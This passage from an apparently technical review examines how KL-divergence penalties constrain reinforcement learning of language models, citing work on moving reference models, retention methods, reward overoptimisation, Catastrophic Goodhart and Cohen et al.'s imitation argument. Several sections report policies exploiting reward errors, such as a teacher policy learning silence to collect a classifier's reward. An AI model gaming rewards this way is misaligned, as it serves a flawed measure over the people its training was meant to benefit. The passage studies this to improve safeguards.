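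Guo and colleagues explain in their supplementary information that a policy can move far from its initial reference model over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances room to explore against stability. They include an ablation of a reward for keeping to one language, but none of the reference updates. They tested R1 widely before and after its first reinforcement learning stage. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 17.8% to 28.2%, while the score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Without a matching run that kept the original reference model, we can't tell how the reference updates affected either score.

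### How far several stages can go

A penalty does limit each stage. The optimal policy scores at least as high on the objective as the reference model, so β times its KL from the reference can't exceed its gain in expected reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, each stage's KL is therefore at most 1/β, which is 2 nats at β = 0.5 but 1,000 nats at β = 0.001.

The total has no such limit. If training reaches the reverse-KL optimum in each stage and then makes it the new reference model, the reward is added to the exponent again every time. After n stages, the policy is

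π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( n · r(y)/β ) / Z_n,

where π_ref is the original reference model and Z_n makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the optimum of a single stage with coefficient β/n. In the running example, where the right answer starts at 0.1, four stages at β = 0.5 give these values:

| Stage | Probability of the right answer | KL from this stage's reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
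|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.858 | 0.361 | 1.584 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.087 | 2.150 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 2.275 |

The stage KLs add up to 0.869 nats, far less than the 2.275 nats between the final policy and the original. A trainer who logs KL only from the current reference model will therefore underestimate the drift from the original. Drift also accumulates with k3 in the loss, which produces a forward KL for a single choice. The right answer's probability is then 0.585, 0.846 and 0.947 after the first three stages. Real stages usually stop well short of their optimum, so the policy should drift more slowly than this.

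Replacing the reference model also makes accidental losses permanent. Suppose the original model chose between two equally good answers in the ratio 9 to 1, and the policy has drifted by chance to 99 to 1. A penalty to the original model pulls the ratio back to 9 to 1, but if the trainer first copies the policy into the reference model, the penalty holds the ratio at 99 to 1.

### Averaged references and Elastic Reset

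A reference model can also follow the policy gradually. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) applies both approaches to DPO and related methods: a hard update that copies the policy every fixed number of steps, and a soft update that moves the reference model's weights slightly towards the policy's at every step. The soft update keeps an exponential moving average:

new reference weights = η · old reference weights + (1 − η) · policy weights

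With η = 0.99, a policy moving at constant speed stays about 100 steps ahead of its reference model. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, analyse the case where the reward's gradient stays the same from step to step. Their equations imply that the policy's speed settles at

(1 − η) / (1 − η + c)

of what it would be without a penalty. Here c is the learning rate times β times the curvature of the KL, meaning how sharply it rises in the direction of travel. If η = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the policy moves at half speed. With a fixed reference model, η is 1 and the policy eventually stops. Any smaller η slows the policy but never stops it while the reward keeps pushing the same way. Training is stable only if c is below 1 + η, because with a larger c each correction overshoots by more than the last.

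Zhang and Ba combined the averaged reference with a more exact KL estimate, computed over the most probable tokens plus one sampled from the rest. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.9% on the competition problems in OlympiadBench, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model with a search engine rose from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. These scores measure how well the models learned their tasks but don't measure what they retained.

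*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that updating the reference model frequently may hinder convergence by constantly changing the objective. Every 100 steps, it checks the average KL over the last 100 batches and refreshes the reference model only if that average exceeds a threshold. This avoids the large log-ratios and noisy gradients that an outdated reference model causes, but it also loosens the constraint when the policy has drifted far.

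Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, moves the policy back instead of moving the reference model forward. The trainer keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. Periodically, it resets the policy to that average, then resets the average to the initial model. Zhang and Ba note that the average never serves as the reference for a KL penalty.

Total drift is limited because each reset restarts the average from the initial model. Suppose training raises a weight by 1 unit per step from a starting value of 0, with η = 0.99 and a reset every 100 steps. At the first reset the weight is 100 and its average is 36.6, so the weight drops to 36.6 and the average to 0. The weight is 59.8 after the second reset and 74.5 after the third. However long training continues at this speed, the weight never exceeds 200 before a reset or 100 after one. With ProRL's resets, the weight would keep rising because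 they leave the policy where it is.

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* measures drift alongside reward, which most of the reasoning recipes do not do. It reports higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps, without explicitly changing the training objective. The experiments covered a small translation benchmark, a film-review task, and a technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B. They are good evidence for the method in RLHF-style training, but they differ greatly from the long reasoning runs for which ProRL and DeepSeek replaced their reference models.

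### Weighting tokens by certainty

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, keep the starting model as the reference but vary the penalty from token to token. Despite the title, they don't remove it. They multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight that depends on how certain the pretrained model is at that point:

certainty = (H_max − H) / H_max

weight = certainty^κ

H is the entropy of the pretrained model's next-token distribution, H_max is the largest possible entropy, and κ is a chosen exponent. Certainty is 1 if the model gives one token all the probability and 0 if it gives every token the same probability.

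Vassoyan and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits, writing each step on a scratchpad, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it longer sums. A correct final result earned a reward of 1. Most of the scratchpad stayed easy for the model, but it tended to treat a longer number as if it had a length seen in the earlier training. They call the tokens where this happens critical tokens, and an error on one of them always led to a wrong answer. With N = 7, the model's certainty on critical tokens was 0.13 below its average on the others, while no other token fell below average.

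If certainty elsewhere is close to 1, a critical token has a certainty of about 0.87. An exponent of 1 would reduce the weight on its penalty only to 0.87, while an exponent of 10 would reduce it to 0.25. In the running example, the lower weight turns β = 0.5 into 0.125 and raises the right answer's optimal probability from 0.451 to 0.997. An exponent that works here may not suit a full-sized language model, because with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, H_max is so large that even a 50/50 choice between two tokens has a certainty of 0.94.

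In the main comparison, the seven-digit model was trained on eight-digit numbers with either the standard or the weighted penalty. The learning curves rose clearly higher with the weighted penalty. The probability of the right choice at two critical tokens often fell back towards its initial value under the standard penalty, but rose and stayed high under the weighted one. The advantage held over a wide range of exponents. The demonstration is convincing, though the task is small. The comparison tracked eight-digit sums and not whether the model could still do shorter ones, so it supports the claim about exploration more than the claim about preservation.

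*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) similarly applies separate constraints to tokens thought to carry knowledge and tokens that direct the reasoning. The two kinds are hard to tell apart. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 as the capital of Australia, its entropy is high although the token is factual. A rule based on entropy would protect this fragile knowledge less than the grammar around it. The opposite error is also possible. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weight doesn't address overconfidence, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer gets the full penalty for correcting it.

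The ordinary KL penalty is already larger for a given change in probability when the token is near-certain. Weighting by certainty increases that difference.

### Prompts outside the training set

A new reference model or a new set of token weights still leaves the penalty measuring KL on the training prompts alone. Written out in full, the usual penalty is

β · E over x in D_task [ KL( π(· | x) || π_ref(· | x) ) ],

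where D_task is the set of prompts that the trainer uses for reinforcement learning. If every prompt is a mathematics problem, the trainer never computes the KL on a medical question or a harmful request.

But the same weights produce the answers to all of these prompts, so an update for mathematics can change the answers to the others. Suppose the probability of a correct medical answer falls from 0.99 to 0.5, with the remaining probability on a single wrong answer both before and after. The reverse KL on that prompt is 1.61 nats, but it adds nothing to the loss or to the logged KL. Penalising drift on mathematics may reduce such side effects indirectly, by making the whole update smaller, but it can't detect or correct them.

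The alternative is to choose a second set of prompts, D_keep, for the behaviour that the developer wants to preserve:

J(π) = E over x in D_task [ E[ r(x, y) ] ] − β · E over x in D_keep [ KL( π(· | x) || π_ref(· | x) ) ]

The prompts in D_keep don't need rewards or correct answers, because the reference model supplies the target. If D_task and D_keep don't overlap, the reward and the penalty no longer depend on the same probabilities, so a sufficiently flexible model could get the maximum reward on D_task and match the reference model exactly on D_keep, whatever the value of β. The reward and the penalty then conflict only because the model uses the same weights for both sets of prompts.

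The extra computation depends on the direction of the KL. With reverse KL, the policy must generate responses to the D_keep prompts throughout training, and the reference model must then process them. Adding 32 D_keep prompts to a batch of 256 training prompts increases generation by an eighth, assuming the same number of responses per prompt and equal response lengths. With forward KL, the reference model can generate its responses once, before training. Minimising the forward KL then amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the stored responses, which requires no further generation for the D_keep prompts and no reference model in memory.

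Replaying old training data, as InstructGPT did with its pretraining gradients, takes a similar amount of compute. It pulls the policy towards the text in the dataset, whereas a KL term pulls it towards what the starting model would write. If later training taught that model to answer questions instead of continuing web pages, replaying web pages doesn't directly preserve the new habit, but replaying the model's own stored answers does. Developers can also use a KL term when they have a model's weights but not its training data. However, a KL term also preserves the model's mistakes, which good data can correct.

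### Preserving only the correct answers

A team at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University tested penalties of this kind in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method, CoKL, tries to avoid preserving mistakes. It takes only the correct responses, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 under each model, and penalises the forward KL between the results:

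KL( π_ref⁺ || π⁺ ),

where the plus sign means "given that the response is correct". In the earlier example with two right answers, at 0.09 and 0.01, CoKL penalises any departure from the 9 to 1 ratio between them. It is zero when the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and never answers wrongly. With a reward for correctness on the same prompts, that policy is the optimum for any β, whereas an ordinary KL penalty leaves some probability on the wrong answer.

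Before training, the reference model answers the chosen prompts, a program checks the answers, and the trainer stores the correct ones. During training, one part of the loss raises the probability of the stored answers, and another lowers the probability of correct answers that the current policy generates. This lets the penalty adjust the proportions of different correct answers without rewarding correctness overall.

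For the retention test, the team trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat, with a reward model scoring the chat responses. Each cell in the table gives the mathematics score, then the chat score. For mathematics, 100 means the model kept all the accuracy it had before chat training, and 0 means it lost as much as a run with no penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score with no penalty.

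| Added term | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Reverse KL, all responses | 68.4 / 85.2 | 26.4 / 101.8 | −340.1 / 78.3 |
| Forward KL, all responses | 70.9 / 92.6 | 72.9 / 98.1 | 45.3 / 101.7 |
| Forward KL, correct responses only | 73.6 / 94.7 | 73.3 / 98.4 | 43.1 / 103.7 |
| CoKL | 72.4 / 100.5 | 75.1 / 101.5 | 45.8 / 104.0 |

All three forward penalties prevented a large part of the forgetting, with little or no loss in chat performance in the two larger models. Reverse KL was unreliable, and with the largest model it reduced mathematics performance far more than using no penalty. The scale exaggerates that difference if the drop without a penalty was small, but reverse KL still did worse, so adding a KL term does not guarantee better retention.

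CoKL has a modest advantage over the simpler method of training on stored correct answers. In mathematics, it scored 1.1 points lower on the smallest model and 1.8 and 2.7 points higher on the others. Most of the mathematics performance that CoKL preserves depends on the part of its loss that uses stored answers. When the team removed that part from the 1.7-billion-parameter run, the mathematics score fell from 75.1 to 3.9. The remaining part requires the policy to generate new responses during training, so the team used only eight prompts per batch to limit computation. Using 16 prompts preserved noticeably more mathematics performance, and using 32 preserved only slightly more than 16.

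The theory behind CoKL also does not fully fit the retention test. Correct mathematics earns no reward during chat training, and the exact CoKL penalty stays at zero if the probabilities of the two right answers fall from 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.009 and 0.001. In practice, when none of the policy's new answers to a prompt is correct, only the push towards the stored answers remains, which helps accuracy recover. The team tried adding an explicit penalty for falling accuracy, but it improved mathematics only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and lowered the combined score on all three models.

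Unlike most work on moving references and weighting tokens, these experiments directly measured whether the models kept an earlier skill. But that skill was mathematics, which the models had just practised and which a program can check. Medical answers or refusals would need a different check or a KL term on all responses. Abilities that D_keep leaves out remain unprotected.

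## What a limit on divergence can and cannot guarantee

KL measures how far the policy's whole distribution has moved from the reference model's on the prompts where a trainer computes it. Developers usually care about something narrower, such as how often the model admits uncertainty or writes insecure code. A small enough KL limits the change in every such behaviour, but on long responses KL easily becomes too large for that limit to be useful.

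### From nats to behaviours

Take any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't show. Let q be its probability under the reference model and p its probability under the policy. Pinsker's inequality says that

|p − q| ≤ √( KL(π || π_ref) / 2 ).

A limit on KL divergence bounds how much the probability of every behaviour can change, including behaviours nobody thought to test. A KL of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 0.1, so a behaviour that appeared in 30% of responses must still appear in 20% to 40% of them. From 2 nats upwards, the bound is 1 or more and rules nothing out, because no probability can change by more than 1.

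The proof is short. For any function f of the response, the policy's average of f is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the reference model's average of exp(f). Let f be t·(1 − q) when the response shows the behaviour and −t·q when it doesn't, for some positive number t. The policy's average of f is then t·(p − q), and the logarithm is at most t²/8. Dividing by t gives

p − q ≤ KL/t + t/8,

which is tightest at t = √(8·KL), where the right-hand side equals √(KL/2). Applying the argument to the absence of the behaviour covers decreases. The same steps work for any reward between 0 and 1, so a policy at a given KL can't raise its expected reward by more than √(KL/2) either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this argument for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, where the largest possible gain is σ·√(2·KL).

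The inequality applies to the KL of whole responses, but training logs often show an average per token. At 0.01 nats per token, the total reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens, and the bound no longer rules anything out. After 2,000 tokens the total is 20 nats, which would allow a policy to always give a response that the reference model gives once in 485 million attempts. Averaging over prompts can also hide changes. An average of 0.02 nats could mean 2 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest, and the average doesn't include prompts outside the training set.

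Choosing β large enough to guarantee a small KL is rarely practical. At the optimum, β times the KL can't exceed the gain in reward, which is at most √(KL/2) for rewards between 0 and 1, so the probability of any behaviour changes by at most 1/(2β). Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 from this bound requires β = 5. In the running example, where the right answer starts at probability 0.1, the optimum at β = 5 raises that probability only to 0.12.

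### The price of a rare behaviour

Pinsker's inequality treats a rise from 50% to 51% like a rise from almost nothing to 1%. The actual costs are very different. The smallest reverse KL that can move a behaviour from q to p is

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ),

and exchanging p and q gives the smallest forward KL.

| Change in the behaviour | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
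|---|---|---|
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| From 1% to one in a million | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| From 1% to never | 0.010 | infinite |
| From 50% to 51% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Reverse KL penalizes acquiring the rare behaviour about eight times as heavily as losing the 1% behaviour, and forward KL does the opposite. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer reverse KL if they are worried about new bad behaviours, and forward KL if they are worried about forgetting.

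But all the finite divergences are small. A trainer who saw a KL of 0.1 nats per response would probably think the policy had hardly moved, yet that is enough to make a behaviour 10,000 times more common, raising it from one in a million responses to 1%. Behaviours that are rarer in the reference model aren't much better protected, because the KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Raising a behaviour from one in a billion to 1% takes 0.151 nats, less than twice as much as starting from one in a million.

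The reward advantage needed for such a change is also small. The tilted reference multiplies the odds of a behaviour by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is its reward advantage over other responses. Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to 1% multiplies its odds by about 10,000, which requires an advantage of 9.2β. At β = 0.04 that is 0.37, more than a third of the reward for a correct answer. At β = 0.001 it is 0.0092, so a reward error of less than 0.01 in favour of a bad habit is enough. Doubling the advantage raises the habit's probability to 99%.

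### A small β with a yes-or-no reward

When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the tilted reference multiplies the odds of being right by exp(1/β). At β = 0.001, the value in DeepSeek-R1's training and the Skywork comparison, this factor has 435 digits. Unless the reference model has essentially no chance of being right, the optimum is almost exactly the reference model conditioned on being right:

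π*(y) ≈ π_ref(y) / q for right responses, and almost 0 for wrong ones,

where q is now the reference model's probability of being right. In the Bayesian interpretation of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the evidence has become practically certain. The KL at this optimum is log(1/q), or 2.3 nats when q is 0.1 and 6.9 nats when q is 0.001. Lowering β further hardly changes it.

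Both of those runs used k3 in the loss. This changes the optimum, but only slightly for a single choice at this β. In the running example, the wrong answer keeps a probability of about 0.0009, and the right responses again keep their relative frequencies.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes KL-regularised training as preserving the reference model while tilting it by the reward. When β is small, the optimal policy keeps little of the reference model except the proportions among equally rewarded responses. Suppose the reference model is right 10% of the time and expresses doubt in 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. It expresses doubt in 46% of all its answers, but the optimal policy does so in only 10%. This happens even though the reward doesn't depend on doubt, and the penalty does nothing to prevent it, because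 the ratio of doubtful to confident right answers is still 1 to 9. But if every possible response to a prompt earns the same reward, the optimal policy for that prompt is the reference model itself, whatever the value of β.

A real run may not reach this optimum. A policy's shortfall in the objective is β times its reverse KL from the tilted reference, so when β is small, a policy can be far from the optimum and still score almost as well. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) extends this formula to sequences of decisions by adding up the KL at each step. In the earlier example, the two right answers have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 under the reference model and about 0.9 and 0.1 at the optimum. At β = 0.001, a policy that always gives the common answer falls short by 0.0001, and one that always gives the rare answer falls short by 0.0023. Both shortfalls are smaller than 0.0047,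 the standard error of the average reward over 4,096 responses from a policy that is right 90% of the time. The penalty's gradient still points towards the right proportions, but it is easily lost in sampling noise, so diversity can disappear even though the exact optimum would preserve it.

A run can also end before the policy has moved far from its starting point. A model that went from 10% to 60% accuracy in a few hundred steps may have kept most of its original behavior because training was short, not because of the penalty.

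### Optimising a learned reward too far

With a learned reward, the tilted reference favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the result in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. The "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement had 6 billion parameters. It labelled about 100,000 pairs of responses, on which the team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, they found that the gold score after reinforcement learning followed

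gold score = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and then falls while the proxy's own score goes on rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

The KL penalty acted like early stopping, as described earlier, because it changed where a run stopped on this curve but didn't raise the curve. Based on this evidence from a single setup, a developer who can measure true quality might do as well by saving checkpoints and choosing the best one. Without that measurement, the developer has to guess where the peak is, even with a KL penalty.

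A KL value that is safe for one training method is not necessarily safe for another. Choosing the best of n samples by proxy score gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach similar proxy scores. The paper also points out that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward, while small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL.

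DPO and similar methods have the same problem, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

How large a KL budget can a reward model support? Aouad and colleagues relate it to the number of comparisons, M. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, the starting policy is blind to reward, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy that learns about rewards only from the comparisons can then gain at most

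σ · √( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Once the KL passes log(1 + 2pM), more divergence can't raise the limit. If p = 0.001, for illustration, this threshold is 6.4 nats for M = 300,000 comparisons and 8.7 nats for three million. Ten times as much data raises the threshold by at most 2.3 nats, which is little compared with the 20 nats that can accumulate over 2,000 tokens. The theorem limits the gain from a larger KL budget but doesn't show that quality must fall past the threshold.

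Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, barely more than the 99.0% explained by log M. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. All these policies came from selecting or reweighting samples, so the result measures how much reward is available at a given KL, and a policy trained by gradient steps may do worse.

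### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a case in which no KL limit above zero helps. They model the measured reward as true utility plus error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL. If true utility is light-tailed, its average under those policies stays close to its average under the reference model, so almost all the apparent improvement is error.

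The policies in the proof behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce a response with an enormous reward. Suppose a response's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model, so rewards above 10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising this probability to one in a thousand adds about 15 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The method stops working with an exponential tail, exp(−t), because adding 10 to the average then requires a divergence of about 10 nats however high the threshold is.

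The theorem requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, which is normal for language models, and it doesn't require the error to be independent of utility. Its main restriction is that the reward must have a heavy tail. A reward with a maximum can't have one, so the theorem doesn't apply to a program that awards 0 or 1, although such a program can still be wrong. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that a trainer may never find these policies, since many other families of policies also score well.

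Measurements suggest that open reward models are light-tailed. The rewards that one 7-billion-parameter model gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama looked roughly normally distributed, although its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring texts found some, but they were so improbable that a policy producing the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out better exploits.

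The paper proves that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the average utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero. This seems to conflict with the falling gold scores reported in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the results differ because error and utility aren't independent in practice.

One example in the paper shows that thin tails don't guarantee that further optimisation keeps improving quality when the error isn't independent of utility. Let utility follow a standard normal distribution. Responses with a utility between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The measured reward is then unbiased at every level of utility. But about 0.5% of all responses fall in this middle range and score 5 or more because of error, while only about three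 in ten million score that high through utility alone. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore selects middle-range responses with large errors, and average utility levels off at 1 instead of growing without bound. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but responses near the top of the range need the smallest error to reach a given score, so they come to dominate.)

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

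Both the rare-behaviour figures and the heavy-tail proof depend on the logarithm in KL, which makes a huge increase in a tiny probability cheap. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalise the ratio itself. Up to constants, their chi-squared penalty is

β · E[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

averaged over the policy's responses. For a response that training has made 1,000 times more probable, the log-ratio is 6.9 and the ratio is 1,000.

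"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" considers offline training, where people compare pairs of responses sampled from the reference model and nobody collects new labels later. The dataset contains few examples of responses the reference model rarely writes, so the learned reward is least reliable for those responses. The paper shows that chi-squared divergence, unlike KL divergence, measures how well the reward's accuracy carries over to a new policy.

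Their method, χPO, adds the ratio to the log-ratio inside DPO's loss, so it includes both penalties. Its optimum can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, where R is the largest possible reward, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and 22,026. If a response that starts with a probability of one in a million earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the KL optimum raises its probability to 2.2% and the combined optimum raises it to about nine in a million.

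Limiting chi-squared divergence would also defeat the heavy-tail construction above. Raising the probability of rewards over 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand added 0.020 nats of KL divergence, but it brings the ratio of policy to reference probability, averaged over the policy's samples, to about a million. More generally, the reward's standard deviation under the reference model limits how much reward a policy can gain at a given chi-squared divergence, so the gain is bounded as long as that standard deviation is finite.

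A policy trained with χPO is guaranteed to fall short of any other policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of labelled pairs and C is the average ratio for that other policy. A policy that always gives an answer with reference probability 0.1 has C = 10, while one that always gives a one-in-a-million answer has C = 1,000,000, so the same guarantee requires 100,000 times as much data. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even if the desired policy is well covered.

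The theorem assumes that preferences follow the logistic model behind DPO, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that the implied rewards are bounded. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and the best β depends on quantities the trainer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues note that collecting new labels during training reduces over-optimisation, so the case for their penalty is weaker when a trainer can do that, and weaker still when a program reliably checks the answers. In the one-in-a-million example, a penalty that blocks a rare exploit would also block an equally rare correct solution.

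### Anchoring to a model that imitates people

A pretrained reference model is an approximation, trained to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a policy close to the reference model doesn't, in general, keep it close to the people the model imitates. Suppose the trusted people never do something, the reference model does it 0.5% of the time, and the policy copies the reference model exactly. The policy's KL from the reference model is zero, and the people's KL from the reference model is 0.005 nats, but the policy's KL from the people is infinite.

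Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that includes every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter ones more weight. After any event with no precedent in the data, this imitator still assigns some probability to people starting to do something new, and simple new behaviours get the most weight. If a program that imitates people until the event and then maximises reward is Δ bits longer than one that only imitates them, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times as much weight, however much data shows people doing nothing of the kind. Switching to that behaviour adds only about 0.69·Δ nats to a policy's KL divergence from the imitator, or about 14 nats if Δ is 20, and this is added only once. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events without precedent keep occurring.

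The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward is harmful, which the paper argues is likely for an imperfect reward and a capable agent. Because the theorem describes a form of reasoning that no computer can carry out, the team also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference model and the environment. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and a classifier rewarded the policy when the student's replies sounded positive. A penalty with a fixed coefficient was hard to tune because it either failed to restrain the policy after it found a good strategy or kept it from learning anything. So the team built the policy so that its KL divergence from the reference model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per episode of 256 tokens.

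The policies learned to say nothing so that the student would reply with nothing, which counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. They used most of their KL budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little KL because the reference model assigned high probability to continued silence. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat policies 88.7% of the time. In longer episodes with the same total budget, silence was as common as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor total KL.

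The experiment confirms that a policy can adopt a simple, unhelpful habit with a one-time increase in KL divergence, then keep it with almost no further increase. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't confirm the rest of the theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being a good strategy, and the outcome was poor conversation, not danger. Today's reference models have also usually been trained further after pretraining, so they are no longer pure imitators, though they still give some probability to behaviour their developers would never approve.

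Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that KL is the wrong measure. They prove that under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the reference model perfectly imitates the trusted people. A limit on KL at least ensures that any action with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. But a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so this guarantee rarely applies exactly.

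"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes using a "pessimistic" imitator as the reference model. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people it imitates would give. With the remaining probability, it asks for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL of the imitator is at least as close to the people. But the imitator is intractable to compute, and nobody had trained a language model to approximate it when the paper was written. An agent built this way would also sometimes have to stop and wait for a person.

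### What small penalties did in failing runs

Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested the KL penalty with rewards that depend on the policy's own probabilities. The formula for the tilted reference assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't predict the outcome for these rewards. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write code and rewarded it for confidence, without checking whether the code worked. They measured confidence in four ways and compared β = 0 with β = 0.005. The table gives peak accuracy on a set of programming problems, then accuracy at the end of the run.

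| Measure of confidence | No penalty | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform distribution | 15.2%, then 9.3% | 15.0%, then 13.0% |
| Low entropy at each token | 16.6%, then 13.9% | 16.0%, then 12.7% |
| Log-probability of the response | 15.1%, then 13.9% | 15.3%, then 14.2% |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.0%, then 13.3% | 15.9%, then 14.1% |

Every run declined after its peak. The largest apparent benefit, in the first row, compares a penalised run at step 80 with an unpenalised one at step 200, so much of it may come from stopping sooner. With the penalty, responses still shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 1,000 and 1,500. Without it, three of the four runs ended up filling nearly the whole 8,192-token limit with almost deterministic text. The penalty therefore changed the form of the collapse and kept the output somewhat more varied. Jin and colleagues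 found that it also slowed the collapse in a 7-billion-parameter model but didn't improve final accuracy much. Correcting the reward helped more than adding the penalty. Training with real test cases and no penalty kept accuracy at about 15% and responses above 5,000 tokens.

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded 3-billion-parameter models for the log-probability they gave to a known answer after writing out their reasoning. This reward can be used for long answers that no program can check. On mathematical proofs, however, the models almost stopped reasoning. Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and its answers became no more predictable than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

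A KL penalty can preserve a model's habit of reasoning even when the habit isn't useful. Raising the KL coefficient or explicitly rewarding length kept the reasoning from shrinking but lowered the log-probability of the correct answers, probably because the reasoning wasn't helping. Before training, the models gave correct proofs a higher probability after shorter reasoning, so the reward favoured brevity from the start. Kwiatkowski and colleagues then trained a model to predict answers given its own reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. Its reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

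## Pretrained knowledge and general skills

When responses are long, a realistic limit on KL guarantees almost nothing about a model's factual recall or reading comprehension, so researchers have to measure how much of these skills survives reinforcement learning. They also have to separate the penalty's effect from that of on-policy sampling, which can preserve much of these skills without any penalty.

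### InstructGPT's benchmark losses

After RLHF with a KL penalty, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT models scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including French-to-English translation and the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tests two ways to reverse the drop in SQuAD and DROP scores after PPO training, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The first is to raise the KL coefficient, β. Even at 2.0, a hundred times the default, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The second is to mix gradients from pretraining text into PPO's updates. With a weight of 20 or more on the pretraining term, both scores recovered and the reward fell only slightly. The paper uses a weight of 27.8 for all model sizes.

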